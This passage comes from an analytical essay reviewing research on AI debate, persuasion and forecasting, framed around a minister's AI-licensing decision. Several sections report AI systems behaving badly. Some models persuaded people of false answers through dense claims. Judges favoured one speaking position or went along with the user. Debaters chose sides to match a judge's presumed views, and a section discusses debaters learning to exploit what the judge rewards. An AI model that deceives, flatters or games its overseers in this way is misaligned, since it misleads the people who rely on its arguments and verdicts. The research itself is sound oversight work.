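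Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came from claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. An automated system extracted the claims from each message and looked them up on the web. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation among 13 averages, and persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways. Claim density also doesn't easily explain why the restricted AI in the table was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, despite making more than twice as many claims.

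Claim density does not measure whether the claims are true. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Counting only accurate claims explained less of the variation in persuasiveness (75%) than counting all claims did, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

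Emphatic wording did not explain why the AI models were more persuasive than the human persuaders. The models used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges, and their lead was just as large after adjusting for both. So an AI system can be very persuasive without sounding especially confident, if it supplies enough apparent facts.

These persuaders had no opponent, so the experiment was closer to consultancy than to debate. A rival AI could have pointed out the false claims that listeners missed, and it could have matched 37 claims with 37 of its own so that neither side gained from quantity. But the judge would then face 74 claims, which would take about two and a half hours to check at two minutes each. Correcting a claim often takes more words than making it, so under a word limit an honest debater may have to leave some false claims unanswered. The experiment also measured agreement with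 policy positions, which have no answer key, so it could not show whether the conversations made anyone's opinion more accurate.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A minister who decides the day after a debate would be deciding while its influence is near its peak. Waiting might weaken the effect of sheer quantity, but the minister might also forget the useful evidence.

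### AI judges

Debate training needs thousands of verdicts, so the judge will usually be an AI model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how much such judges' verdicts depend on which side has the better advocate, using a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The researchers used 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed, drawn from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI advocates wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges then chose a winner, with the same model at two reasoning levels counted as two judges.

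The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so the merits of the cases should cancel out over many trials. If advocate X still beats advocate Y more than half the time, its arguments must be the reason. They define persuadability for a pair of advocates as

|X's wins − Y's wins| / (2 × number of trials).

A score of 0 means the two advocates win equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always wins. On average across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the gap between advocates was greatest, the stronger one won 63% to just over 90% of the time. Researchers could apply the same measure to debates about 2040, because it requires only the judges' verdicts.

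A stronger advocate may deserve to win if it finds better legal points. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case and set it against the same model without the summary. The informed version won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. Content therefore affected who won, but it is harder to say how much of the stronger advocate's remaining advantage came from style.

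A judge can be hard to persuade because it barely distinguishes between the arguments. This was true of GPT-5-nano, a small model that was among the hardest judges to persuade when it did little reasoning. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its verdict in 58% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from random verdicts. Reversal changed 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 14% to 18% of those given by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some verdicts would probably have changed on a second run in the same order. By the paper's significance tests, seven of the twenty judges consistently favoured one speaking position, five of them the second and two the first.

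Having an opponent in the debate made a large difference to some models. Suttle and Lillis also asked each judge to decide a case without arguments, then showed it only an argument for the side it had not chosen. Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning changed its answer 7% of the time, while a version of Qwen3-32B did so 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answer when it saw only the argument, but did so in more than half of the trials when it could also see its own earlier reply. The researchers connect this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user. In a debate, the judge sees two conflicting views, so it has no single user to agree with.

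AI judges are also sensitive to order on questions outside law. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare pairs of answers to 650 questions, showing every pair in both orders. The answers in easy pairs came from models of very different ability, while those in hard pairs all came from a single model, as in a debate between two copies. The table compares these results with those from the Brown debates.

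| Measure | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the altered side in the detective debates | 8.6 points | About 25 points |
| Inconsistent choices when the order changed, easy pairs | 15% | 7% to 28% |
| Inconsistent choices when the order changed, hard pairs | 33% | 25% to 57% |

Neither comparison is quite fair. The 25-point figure comes from adding up the AI verdicts published by Liu and colleagues, who had selected those debates because the arguments swayed these same judges. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the human figures come from a sample of 50 questions, and different people judged the two orders, so the percentages include ordinary disagreement between people. One person judging both orders might have been more consistent. The AI models in that experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may also be more consistent.

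The evidence on length in AI judges has the same weakness. In the detective debates, the judges chose the first speaker 65% of the time when its speeches were longer, and 13% of the time when the second speaker's were longer. The filter guaranteed some difference in this direction, so little can be inferred about ordinary debates from the size of the gap. None of these experiments isolated the effect of a dominant tone. The closest feature they tested was technical vocabulary, which can make a speaker sound authoritative. It also influenced the AI judges, but those debates had passed the filter too.

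The choice of AI judge may matter more than the choice between AI and human judges. In 32 of the altered detective debates, GPT-5.4 first favoured the side whose speeches the researchers left unchanged, and it switched to the altered side in 23 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in only 4 of its 32 such debates. But Gemini accused the innocent suspect in all 17 debates about the missing briefcase, so a judge that is rarely swayed by presentation can still be consistently wrong.

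### What equal length and swapped order can cancel

A procedure can cancel an advantage if it can give that advantage to both sides in turn. Speaking order is the easiest case. Suppose that the arguments alone would give one side log-odds of m, and that a judge adds b to whichever side speaks first. Over two debates, the side's log-odds are

m + b when it speaks first, m − b when it speaks second, and m on average.

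If one side's arguments merit 60% and b is 0.6, the judge gives that side 73% when it speaks first and 45% when it speaks second. The winner therefore depends on the speaking order, but averaging the log-odds from both orders gives 60%.

An AI judge can easily evaluate a debate in both speaking orders, starting afresh each time. A person who has read a debate once cannot judge it again with an open mind, so organisers would need a separate group of people for each order. When speeches reply to each other, the debaters must also hold the debate twice, because reordering the transcript would put replies before the points they address.

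Swapping the order corrects for a judge's consistent preference for one position, but it doesn't make an inconsistent judge reliable. A judge that picks at random will give the same verdict in both orders half the time, so two matching verdicts are weak evidence that the arguments decided the outcome. Feng and colleagues reduced inconsistency by 16% by having judges write down their criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. Combining the votes of several models also helped a little.

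A word limit stops one side from winning by writing more, but one side can still fit more claims into the same number of words. The restricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment still made about 12 factual claims in each conversation. Organisers could also limit the number of claims, which would give the judge time to check each one. Either limit can hurt the side that is right if its case takes longer to explain.

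The two models should also trade sides, to control for differences in skill and vocabulary. The licensing question then needs four debates, with each model arguing each side in each order. If the same model wins all four, the judge is probably responding to the model rather than to the case for or against the licence.

Some advantages belong to the position itself, so swapping the models, the lengths or the speaking order cannot remove them. An accident makes a more dramatic story whichever model tells it, and a minister who hopes to avoid a fight with industry will prefer the case against licensing at any length and in either order. The favoured side would then tend to win all four debates, and the verdicts alone would not show whether it won because of this advantage or because the evidence supported it.

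## Experiments in which people and models argue about forecasts

Some studies have people or models argue about forecasts that can soon be checked, such as whether New York will be warmer in two weeks. Others use questions that nobody can settle, so experimenters can't measure accuracy. These are closer to the minister's problem, because the outcome of the licensing question will come too late to show which debater deserved to win.

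### Persuasion about the next two weeks

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans for an online experiment. Some took a ten-question quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Every question had two possible answers, and the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right one or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that the persuader's messages might or might not help. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won a £10 bonus.

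About two thirds of the questions were factual. Some were trivia, and others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as the Incan civilisation with a fictional "Shiamesh" one. The rest were forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would close higher in two weeks. Nobody knew those answers yet, so the experimenters told the persuaders what had happened over the previous two weeks and treated a continuation of that trend as the "right" side. Two weeks later, they scored the quiz takers against what had happened.

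People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of all questions correctly. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction.

The paper charts accuracy on the forecasts alone but doesn't print the figures. It does report results with the forecasts left out, and Claude's effects then grow to about +14 and −19 points. Since forecasts made up about a third of the quiz, Claude's effects on them were probably near +9 and −7 points. These are rough estimates, and rounding alone could shift them by a point.

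The same subtraction works for compliance, the share of answers that matched the side the persuader was arguing for.

| Questions | Persuader | Argued for the right answer or the trend | Argued against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Claude | 94% | 40% | 54 points |
| Factual | People | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| Forecasts (estimated) | Claude | 78% | 57% | 21 points |
| Forecasts (estimated) | People | 76% | 50% | 26 points |

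Claude got its way about two thirds of the time on both kinds of question. But arguing for the right answer helped it much less on forecasts. The log-odds of compliance can be split into the persuader's general pull and the advantage of being on the right side:

log-odds of compliance = pull ± advantage of the right side.

For Claude, the right side's advantage is about 1.6 on factual questions and 0.5 on forecasts. Many quiz takers already knew that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, so persuaders couldn't easily convince them otherwise. They had much less knowledge to help them resist persuasion about the next fortnight's share prices.

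Claude may not always have argued for the side the experimenters intended, because it was told to treat the outcome it thought most likely as the correct one. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore also classified the arguments afterwards, and using that classification changes the two estimates for Claude by less than two points.

The effect on accuracy also depended on whether the trends continued. If switching the persuader's side changes the share of people who choose the trend by m, and a fraction h of the trends continue, then

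change in accuracy = m × (2h − 1).

About 78% of quiz takers chose the trend when Claude argued for it and 43% when Claude argued against it, so m is 35 points. The trend continued on 14 of the 18 forecasting questions, which gives a change in accuracy of 19 points, close to the 16 points suggested by the accuracy figures. If only nine trends had continued, Claude would have been just as persuasive, but the effect on accuracy would have been zero. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on only 18 outcomes, even though hundreds of people answered the questions.

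Talking to a persuader also made people overconfident, because it raised their confidence without making them more accurate overall. Those who took the quiz alone reported average confidence of 66.5%, a little below their accuracy. Those who talked to Claude reported 78.9% but got only about 69% right, averaged across its helpful and harmful assignments. With human persuaders, average confidence was 75.3% and accuracy was about 70%.

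Some of Claude's advantage may have come from emphatic wording. It used words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally" more densely than the human persuaders, and the density of these words predicted compliance. Hedges such as "maybe" did not predict compliance, although people used them about 40% more often than the models. The result for hedges fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that an adviser loses little by expressing uncertainty honestly. The result for emphatic words fits less well with the text-message experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI models used fewer of them than people and still persuaded more. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned the word analysis in advance, and it pooled all types of question, so emphasis may matter more or less for forecasts.

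Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank during the quiz. When Claude argued for wrong answers, compliance fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points from the first to the last, but there was no clear fall when it argued for right answers. Participants who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while a model argued against it were less likely to follow that model afterwards. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way.

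This resembles the weight-guessing experiments, where confident advisers lost credibility once people saw that they were wrong. But the quiz takers didn't learn the answers until the end, so they could catch Claude only on questions they could already answer. Nobody can be sure of a forecast, such as share prices two weeks ahead, so in a quiz made up entirely of forecasts, Claude might have misled people as often at the end as at the start.

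The experiment was a consultancy, so Claude had no opponent. An opponent could have told the quiz taker about the trend whenever Claude argued against it, which would have been good advice on most of these questions. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, so it adds no evidence about forecasts. On factual questions the results were similar, and DeepSeek raised quiz takers' accuracy by 8.3 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 17.5 points when it was deceptive.

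### Four months of argument about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 experts on threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on questions that had resolved. The two groups argued at length, but its main questions ran to 2100.

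Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its arguments, and everyone could revise their forecasts once more. The organisers offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

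| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI, but experts' estimates of extinction risk were seven or eight times as high as the other group's for both AI and nuclear war. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from a general sense of how dangerous the world is, which evidence about AI would not easily change.

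Raising a superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk from 1% to 6% requires strong evidence. The odds have to rise from 1:99 to about 1:16, so an expert would have to present evidence that is roughly six times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. A debater can rarely show that a present-day fact meets this standard.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The paper argues that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing clues about the distant future as ideal statisticians would, but makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already thought, and did so more freely when they were less at risk of embarrassment. An extreme forecast about next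 year may soon make a forecaster look foolish, but nobody will embarrass today's forecasters over their predictions for 2100.

Two findings support this account. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also expected other people's long-run estimates of AI risk to be higher than they were.

The first finding has a more charitable explanation. Someone may sincerely expect little to go wrong until AI systems become far more capable than people, and then expect disaster. That person would agree with a sceptic about the next few years but disagree about the rest of the century. The tournament report found surprisingly high agreement between the most and least worried forecasters on 45 shorter-run indicators. Under either explanation, this agreement is expected, and events in the next few years can do little to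 settle the two sides' argument. The second finding is harder to explain charitably, because participants could have learned what others thought by reading their forecasts.

The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled that replies in comment threads often took more than a week. One said that by then he had forgotten the details of his own reasoning, and he described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A later adversarial collaboration on AI risk involved more direct discussion but also left most of the gap in place.

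The wording of the question made a far larger difference in a separate survey of the public. According to a commenter who had read the full report, people's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought wording would affect tournament participants less, because most had already considered the subject and were used to probabilities. Still, asking for a percentage may influence an inexperienced judge's forecast before the debate starts.

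The tournament came closest to the licensing debate in subject matter, since people argued both sides of forecasts that they would not see resolved. But it had no separate judge, because every participant both argued a side and judged the other side's arguments, and most had a position to defend. A minister who has never thought about AI accidents would probably change their views more than these participants did, though one with twenty years of opinions about regulation might not.

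### When a group adopts the right answer

Groups often do much better than this on other problems. One example is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". In a 1998 experiment, David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9% of students working alone solved a version of it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Once somebody has found the answer, they can show the others why it is right.

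The psychologist Patrick Laughlin built a theory of group decisions on this point. He placed tasks on a scale from intellective ones, which have an answer that one member can demonstrate to the others, to judgmental ones, which do not. In 1986, he and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for demonstrating an answer:

- The members accept the same system of rules, such as arithmetic.
- They have enough information to find the answer within that system.
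- Those who have not found it know enough to recognise it when someone proposes it.
- The member who has found it has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

Laughlin found that on mathematical problems, a group usually adopted the right answer if a single member had it, a pattern called "truth wins". On general knowledge and other tasks where the answer is harder to demonstrate, that member usually needed one supporter. On judgmental tasks, such as deciding a mock trial, groups mostly followed the majority.

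A group's accuracy can depend heavily on how many correct members it needs to reach the right answer. If each member of a five-person group has a 30% chance of finding the answer alone, and one correct member is enough, 83% of groups will get it right. If the group needs two, 47% will. If it needs a majority, only 16% will, so discussion makes the group less accurate than its average member.

A forecast for 2040 fails the second of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, because the information that would settle it does not exist yet. It probably also fails the third, because a minister who has not worked out that the risk is 10% cannot reliably recognise 10% as the right figure when a debater proposes it. Some parts of the licensing question, such as how many firms are above the proposed threshold, still meet all four conditions, and on those an honest debater can win the way a student does in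 the card puzzle.

Teams can nevertheless improve forecasts. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project in an American government forecasting tournament that began in 2011. They randomly assigned volunteers to forecast world events alone or in online teams. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals after the first year. Team members shared news, questioned each other's reasons and urged each other to update their forecasts.

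The Good Judgment teams' questions usually resolved within months, so the teams could also see from their Brier scores how they were doing. The teams in the existential-risk tournament had no such scores for their 2100 forecasts. The Good Judgment teams became more accurate while the existential-risk teams failed to agree, but accuracy and agreement are different outcomes, so the comparison doesn't establish that feedback explains the difference. Nobody will know for a long time whether the existential-risk teams' discussions made their forecasts better or worse.

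Agreement can also mislead a judge. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students in Zurich answered numerical questions about Switzerland, and some could see the others' answers before revising their own. Those students' estimates became more alike and they grew more confident, but their average got no closer to the truth. A judge who sees two debaters converge on 10% should ask whether one of them gave a reason the other could check.

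### AI debates on questions of opinion

Researchers can study AI debates on questions whose answers can't be checked if they measure something other than accuracy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used moral dilemmas and contentious questions, including whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The researchers asked four models 300 such questions, five times each and then reworded. On 145 of them, every model's answers stayed stable, and the researchers treated these answers as the models' prior beliefs.

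The models then debated each other on these questions, with three turns of about 200 words for each side. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates when both sides wrote at the same time. Claude Sonnet 4 won about half, GPT-4o somewhat fewer and Gemini 2.0 Flash fewer still. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed.

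Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared the models' beliefs. It tended to choose the same position on a question whichever models were debating and whichever side each one took. Its agreement with itself was 84.5% in these debates and 85.9% in debates where the sides spoke in turn. Random verdicts would have given about 58% and 61%, if agreement means the share of verdicts that went to the position the judge chose more often on each question. If the debaters mostly shared the judge's beliefs, they would have won more often when defending them, without arguing any better.

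Quality ratings give some support to this second reading. The researchers showed another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, without revealing which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to prefer the argument against the debater's belief, especially for clarity and relevance. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own belief takes more effort, which produces more elaborate arguments. If so, the judge was often choosing the less polished case. However, the two results came from different models, and the ratings concerned single arguments rather than whole debates.

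In the debates where the sides spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker, who had the last word, in five of the six pairings.

Letting debaters choose their own side created a different problem. Before debates in which the models took turns, the researchers described the judge to one of the models as a person whose outlook conflicted with that model's belief. The models often chose to defend the view they presumed the judge held, though they rarely abandoned their own without such a description. Two debaters who can choose their answers and know that the minister distrusts regulation might therefore both argue against the licence, and the minister could mistake this for agreement between two honest forecasters.

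These debates had two sides, a separate judge and no answer key, as the licensing debate would. But most of the questions were about what somebody should do, which belongs to the value branch. A judge that nearly always votes for its own opinion on a moral dilemma might be more open to arguments about how many accidents there will be by 2040. The experiment also had no outcomes to check the judge's opinions against, so it could not show whether the judge was right to keep them.

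### AI systems that discuss forecasts

*Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting*, an anonymous 2025 workshop submission, checked forecasts against known outcomes. It used 483 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Manifold that were asked before 2024 and resolved in 2024 or 2025. Twenty copies of a model discussed each question in pairs over four rounds, in messages of at most 75 tokens (about 55 words). The table compares Brier scores for a model working alone with scores after discussion. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

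| Model | Alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.282 | 0.275 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.445 | 0.319 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.354 | 0.315 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.375 | 0.342 |

Discussion improved every score, but every model still did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%. The paper reports statistically significant gains for Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. It gives Llama-3.1-8B's gain as 19.7%, but the two scores in the table produce a different figure. The 0.282 may be a misprint, since the paper also reports that all the models did at least 31% worse than always guessing 50%.

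According to the paper, discussion helped only by making the models less sure. To show this, it compares discussion with a mechanical correction that pulls every forecast towards 50%:

corrected forecast = (1 − λ) × original forecast + λ × 0.5.

For example, a λ of 0.74 changes a forecast of 95% to 62%. When the researchers used the best λ for each model, forecasts made with and without discussion scored nearly the same, between 0.20 and 0.25. They conclude that the conversations added some doubt but did not improve the reasoning.

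That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The best λ for Qwen-7B was 0.97, which turns 95% into 51%, and almost any set of forecasts would score about 0.25 after such a strong correction. Any useful information from the discussion would have disappeared too. A fairer test would measure whether discussion raised the probabilities of events that happened above those of events that didn't. Pulling every forecast towards 50% doesn't change their order, so the correction couldn't explain an improvement in the order.

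The paper also reports that discussion made larger models overconfident. For Llama-3.1-70B, the best λ rose from 0.75 to 0.85 after discussion, although its Brier score improved slightly. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, where each model was assigned a side, models became more confident of winning with each speech. The agents in this paper had no assigned sides, and at least some became less certain. If further experiments confirm that difference, a minister might get better-calibrated forecasts by having models discuss the question before anyone assigns them sides.

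The models in the table are small or old, and newer ones forecast far better. None of them could match Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.134 on the questions of Bosse and colleagues. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models a harder task. Each model worked through a day-by-day replay of the news from January to March 2026 and revised its forecasts on 330 questions. The questions listed no options, so the models had to think of possible answers themselves, naming up to five and giving each a probability.

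The score for a question is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over all the answers. A model that gives 40% to the right answer and 30% to a wrong one scores

1 − (0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.55.

Full confidence in the right answer scores 1, making no forecast scores 0, and full confidence in a wrong answer scores −1. GPT-5.5 did best. The answer it rated most likely was right 25% of the time, and it was the only model with a positive average score on the first day. Several models did worse than if they had made no forecasts.

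GPT-5.5 was also often overconfident. On 27.4% of the questions it got wrong, it gave a wrong answer a probability of at least 50%. GLM 5.1 was the most cautious model, at only 3.7%, but it forecast poorly because it seldom updated in response to the news. A judge who preferred cautious forecasters would have picked GLM 5.1 over the best forecaster.

The models in Goel and colleagues' study kept notes, and they sometimes came to treat reasons they had written down earlier as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. No one in the study was trying to persuade anyone, but a debater that prepares a case over many steps could convince itself in the same way.

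### Measuring persuasion and accuracy in the same debate

Each of these studies has some, but not all, of three features: a two-sided AI debate, forecasts that later resolved, and separate scores for persuasion and accuracy.

| Study | Two sides argue | Separate judge | Forecasts | Scored against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | No | Yes | A third of the questions | Yes |
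| Karger and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Not for 2100 |
| Carro and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* | No assigned sides | No | Yes | Yes |

An experiment that combined them would record the judge's probability before and after each debate and wait for the outcome. If the judge moves from b to a, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

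persuasion = the distance from b to a, and accuracy gained = (b − y)² − (a − y)².

A debate can make a judge's forecast less accurate even when the debater on the likelier side wins. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and the judge starts at 50%. The debater arguing that it will happen persuades the judge to move to 80%. In a simple count of verdicts, this would be a success for truth as well as persuasion. But the judge's expected Brier score, where lower is better, has risen from 0.25 to 0.28.

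Experimenters would need many questions to see this. On each question, the judge's score improves by 0.21 if the event happens and worsens by 0.39 if it doesn't, for an average loss of only 0.03. By the same calculation that gave 36 questions for the forecaster who says 95% instead of 70%, experimenters would need about 260 independent questions, compared with the quiz's 18, for a 95% chance that the average shows a loss.

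## Substitutes for the missing outcome

The minister cannot wait until 2040 for the outcome, although an experimenter can let a few hundred short-run questions resolve. Anyone who wants to reward the more accurate debater in 2027 has to score something other than the outcome, such as the debaters' past forecasts or how closely they agree with other forecasters. A debater trained to win will probably learn to exploit any errors that score misses.

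### Track records

A judge could start by comparing the debaters' average Brier scores on questions that have already resolved, and give more weight to the debater with the better score. This works only if forecasters who predict the next year or two well also predict the distant future well.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allowed a partial test, because its participants also forecast short-run events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the various long-term risks were.

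This means the records could not settle the argument between the two groups. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. With 38 questions, chance could also hide a real difference in skill. Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run forecasts, since nobody yet knows whose forecasts for 2100 are right.

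The comparison also depends on which questions the judge counts. On four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that experts had put at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. But superforecasters came closer on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. A debater could therefore cite the questions on which its record is best and argue that they are the most relevant.

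A forecaster can also build a good short-run record by expecting little to happen. The tournament's individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Suppose a debater gives 0% to 38 unrelated events that each have a 2% chance. There is a 46% chance that none happens, and the debater would then have a perfect score and beat an honest rival who said 2% each time. The same habit would lead the debater to dismiss the risk of an AI accident, and its record would seem to justify this.

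The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, after the minister will have decided. The results may show whether the forecasters who did well over two or three years also do well over eight.

### What AI forecasters' records cover

An AI debater can answer thousands of questions, so a judge could have a much longer track record for it than for most people. AI forecasting on short-run questions has improved quickly. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 200 questions, and expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. By July 2026, several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

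The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for differences between their questions and the newer ones. Good Judgment had already objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison was not head-to-head. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the comparison, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

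Other contests have put people and AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In September 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

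Some of this success may depend on information that a debate about 2040 would lack. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat the price they received. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price. A system that mostly copied the price would look like a good forecaster, but the licensing question has no market price to copy.

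The licensing question also has four features that may make it harder for AI systems to forecast. It is conditional on a policy, asks what the policy would cause, concerns AI, and has a distant deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, lists all four as areas where nobody has shown that AI forecasters keep their accuracy. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

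Even the best human forecasters lose accuracy as the deadline moves further away. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is less than one of the minister's thirteen years.

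Developers can quickly produce a long record by having a model forecast past events from old news, but the model's training data may already include the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises analyses by Metaculus, warns that telling a model to ignore such information doesn't solve this. The judge should therefore prefer a record of forecasts that the debater made before the outcomes were known.

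### Judges trained on resolved questions

Developers could also train the judge on debates about past questions whose outcomes are known, adjusting it to predict what happened. They would then stop training it and have it judge the licensing debate.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a test of the training stage on reading comprehension questions. A debater model based on Claude 2 wrote one argument for each of two answers about a passage the judge couldn't see. The debater learned to write arguments the judge preferred, and the judge learned to predict the correct answer on 1,586 questions.

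The researchers then tested the judge on 500 other questions. Its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A comparison judge, which saw the questions but no arguments, stayed at about 67%. The main judge therefore seems to have learned something about arguments that also applied to new questions.

The new questions came from the same reading test, however, and a forecast about 2040 is much less like the training material. Suppose x stands for everything the judge notices about an argument, such as its sources, calculations and tone. The judge's training carries over if

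chance that an argument with features x is right on resolved questions = the same chance on unresolved questions.

Forecasts about AI give some reason to doubt that a judge trained on forecasts that can be checked will also judge well those that can't. On most subjects, a forecaster does well by starting from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusting a little. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may be an exception, where broad theories about the effects of larger models have worked better than historical frequencies. A judge trained mainly on elections, wars and share prices would learn to trust the debater who stays close to those frequencies, and might then trust the wrong debater about AI.

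Some evidence also favours training on resolved questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Foresight-32B, a model trained on past questions and their outcomes, had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions it had not seen. A much larger model without this training did worse, at 0.211. But Foresight-32B is a forecaster, not a judge of debates, and nobody was writing arguments to mislead it.

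Debaters can also learn what the judge rewards, which makes its judgments less reliable. Suppose 80% of debaters who are right break their forecast into separate steps, but only 40% of those who are wrong do. A judge that initially gives a debater a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 67% when it sees the steps. Once every debater has learned to include them, the steps no longer help distinguish right from wrong, but a judge that isn't retrained will still move to 67%.

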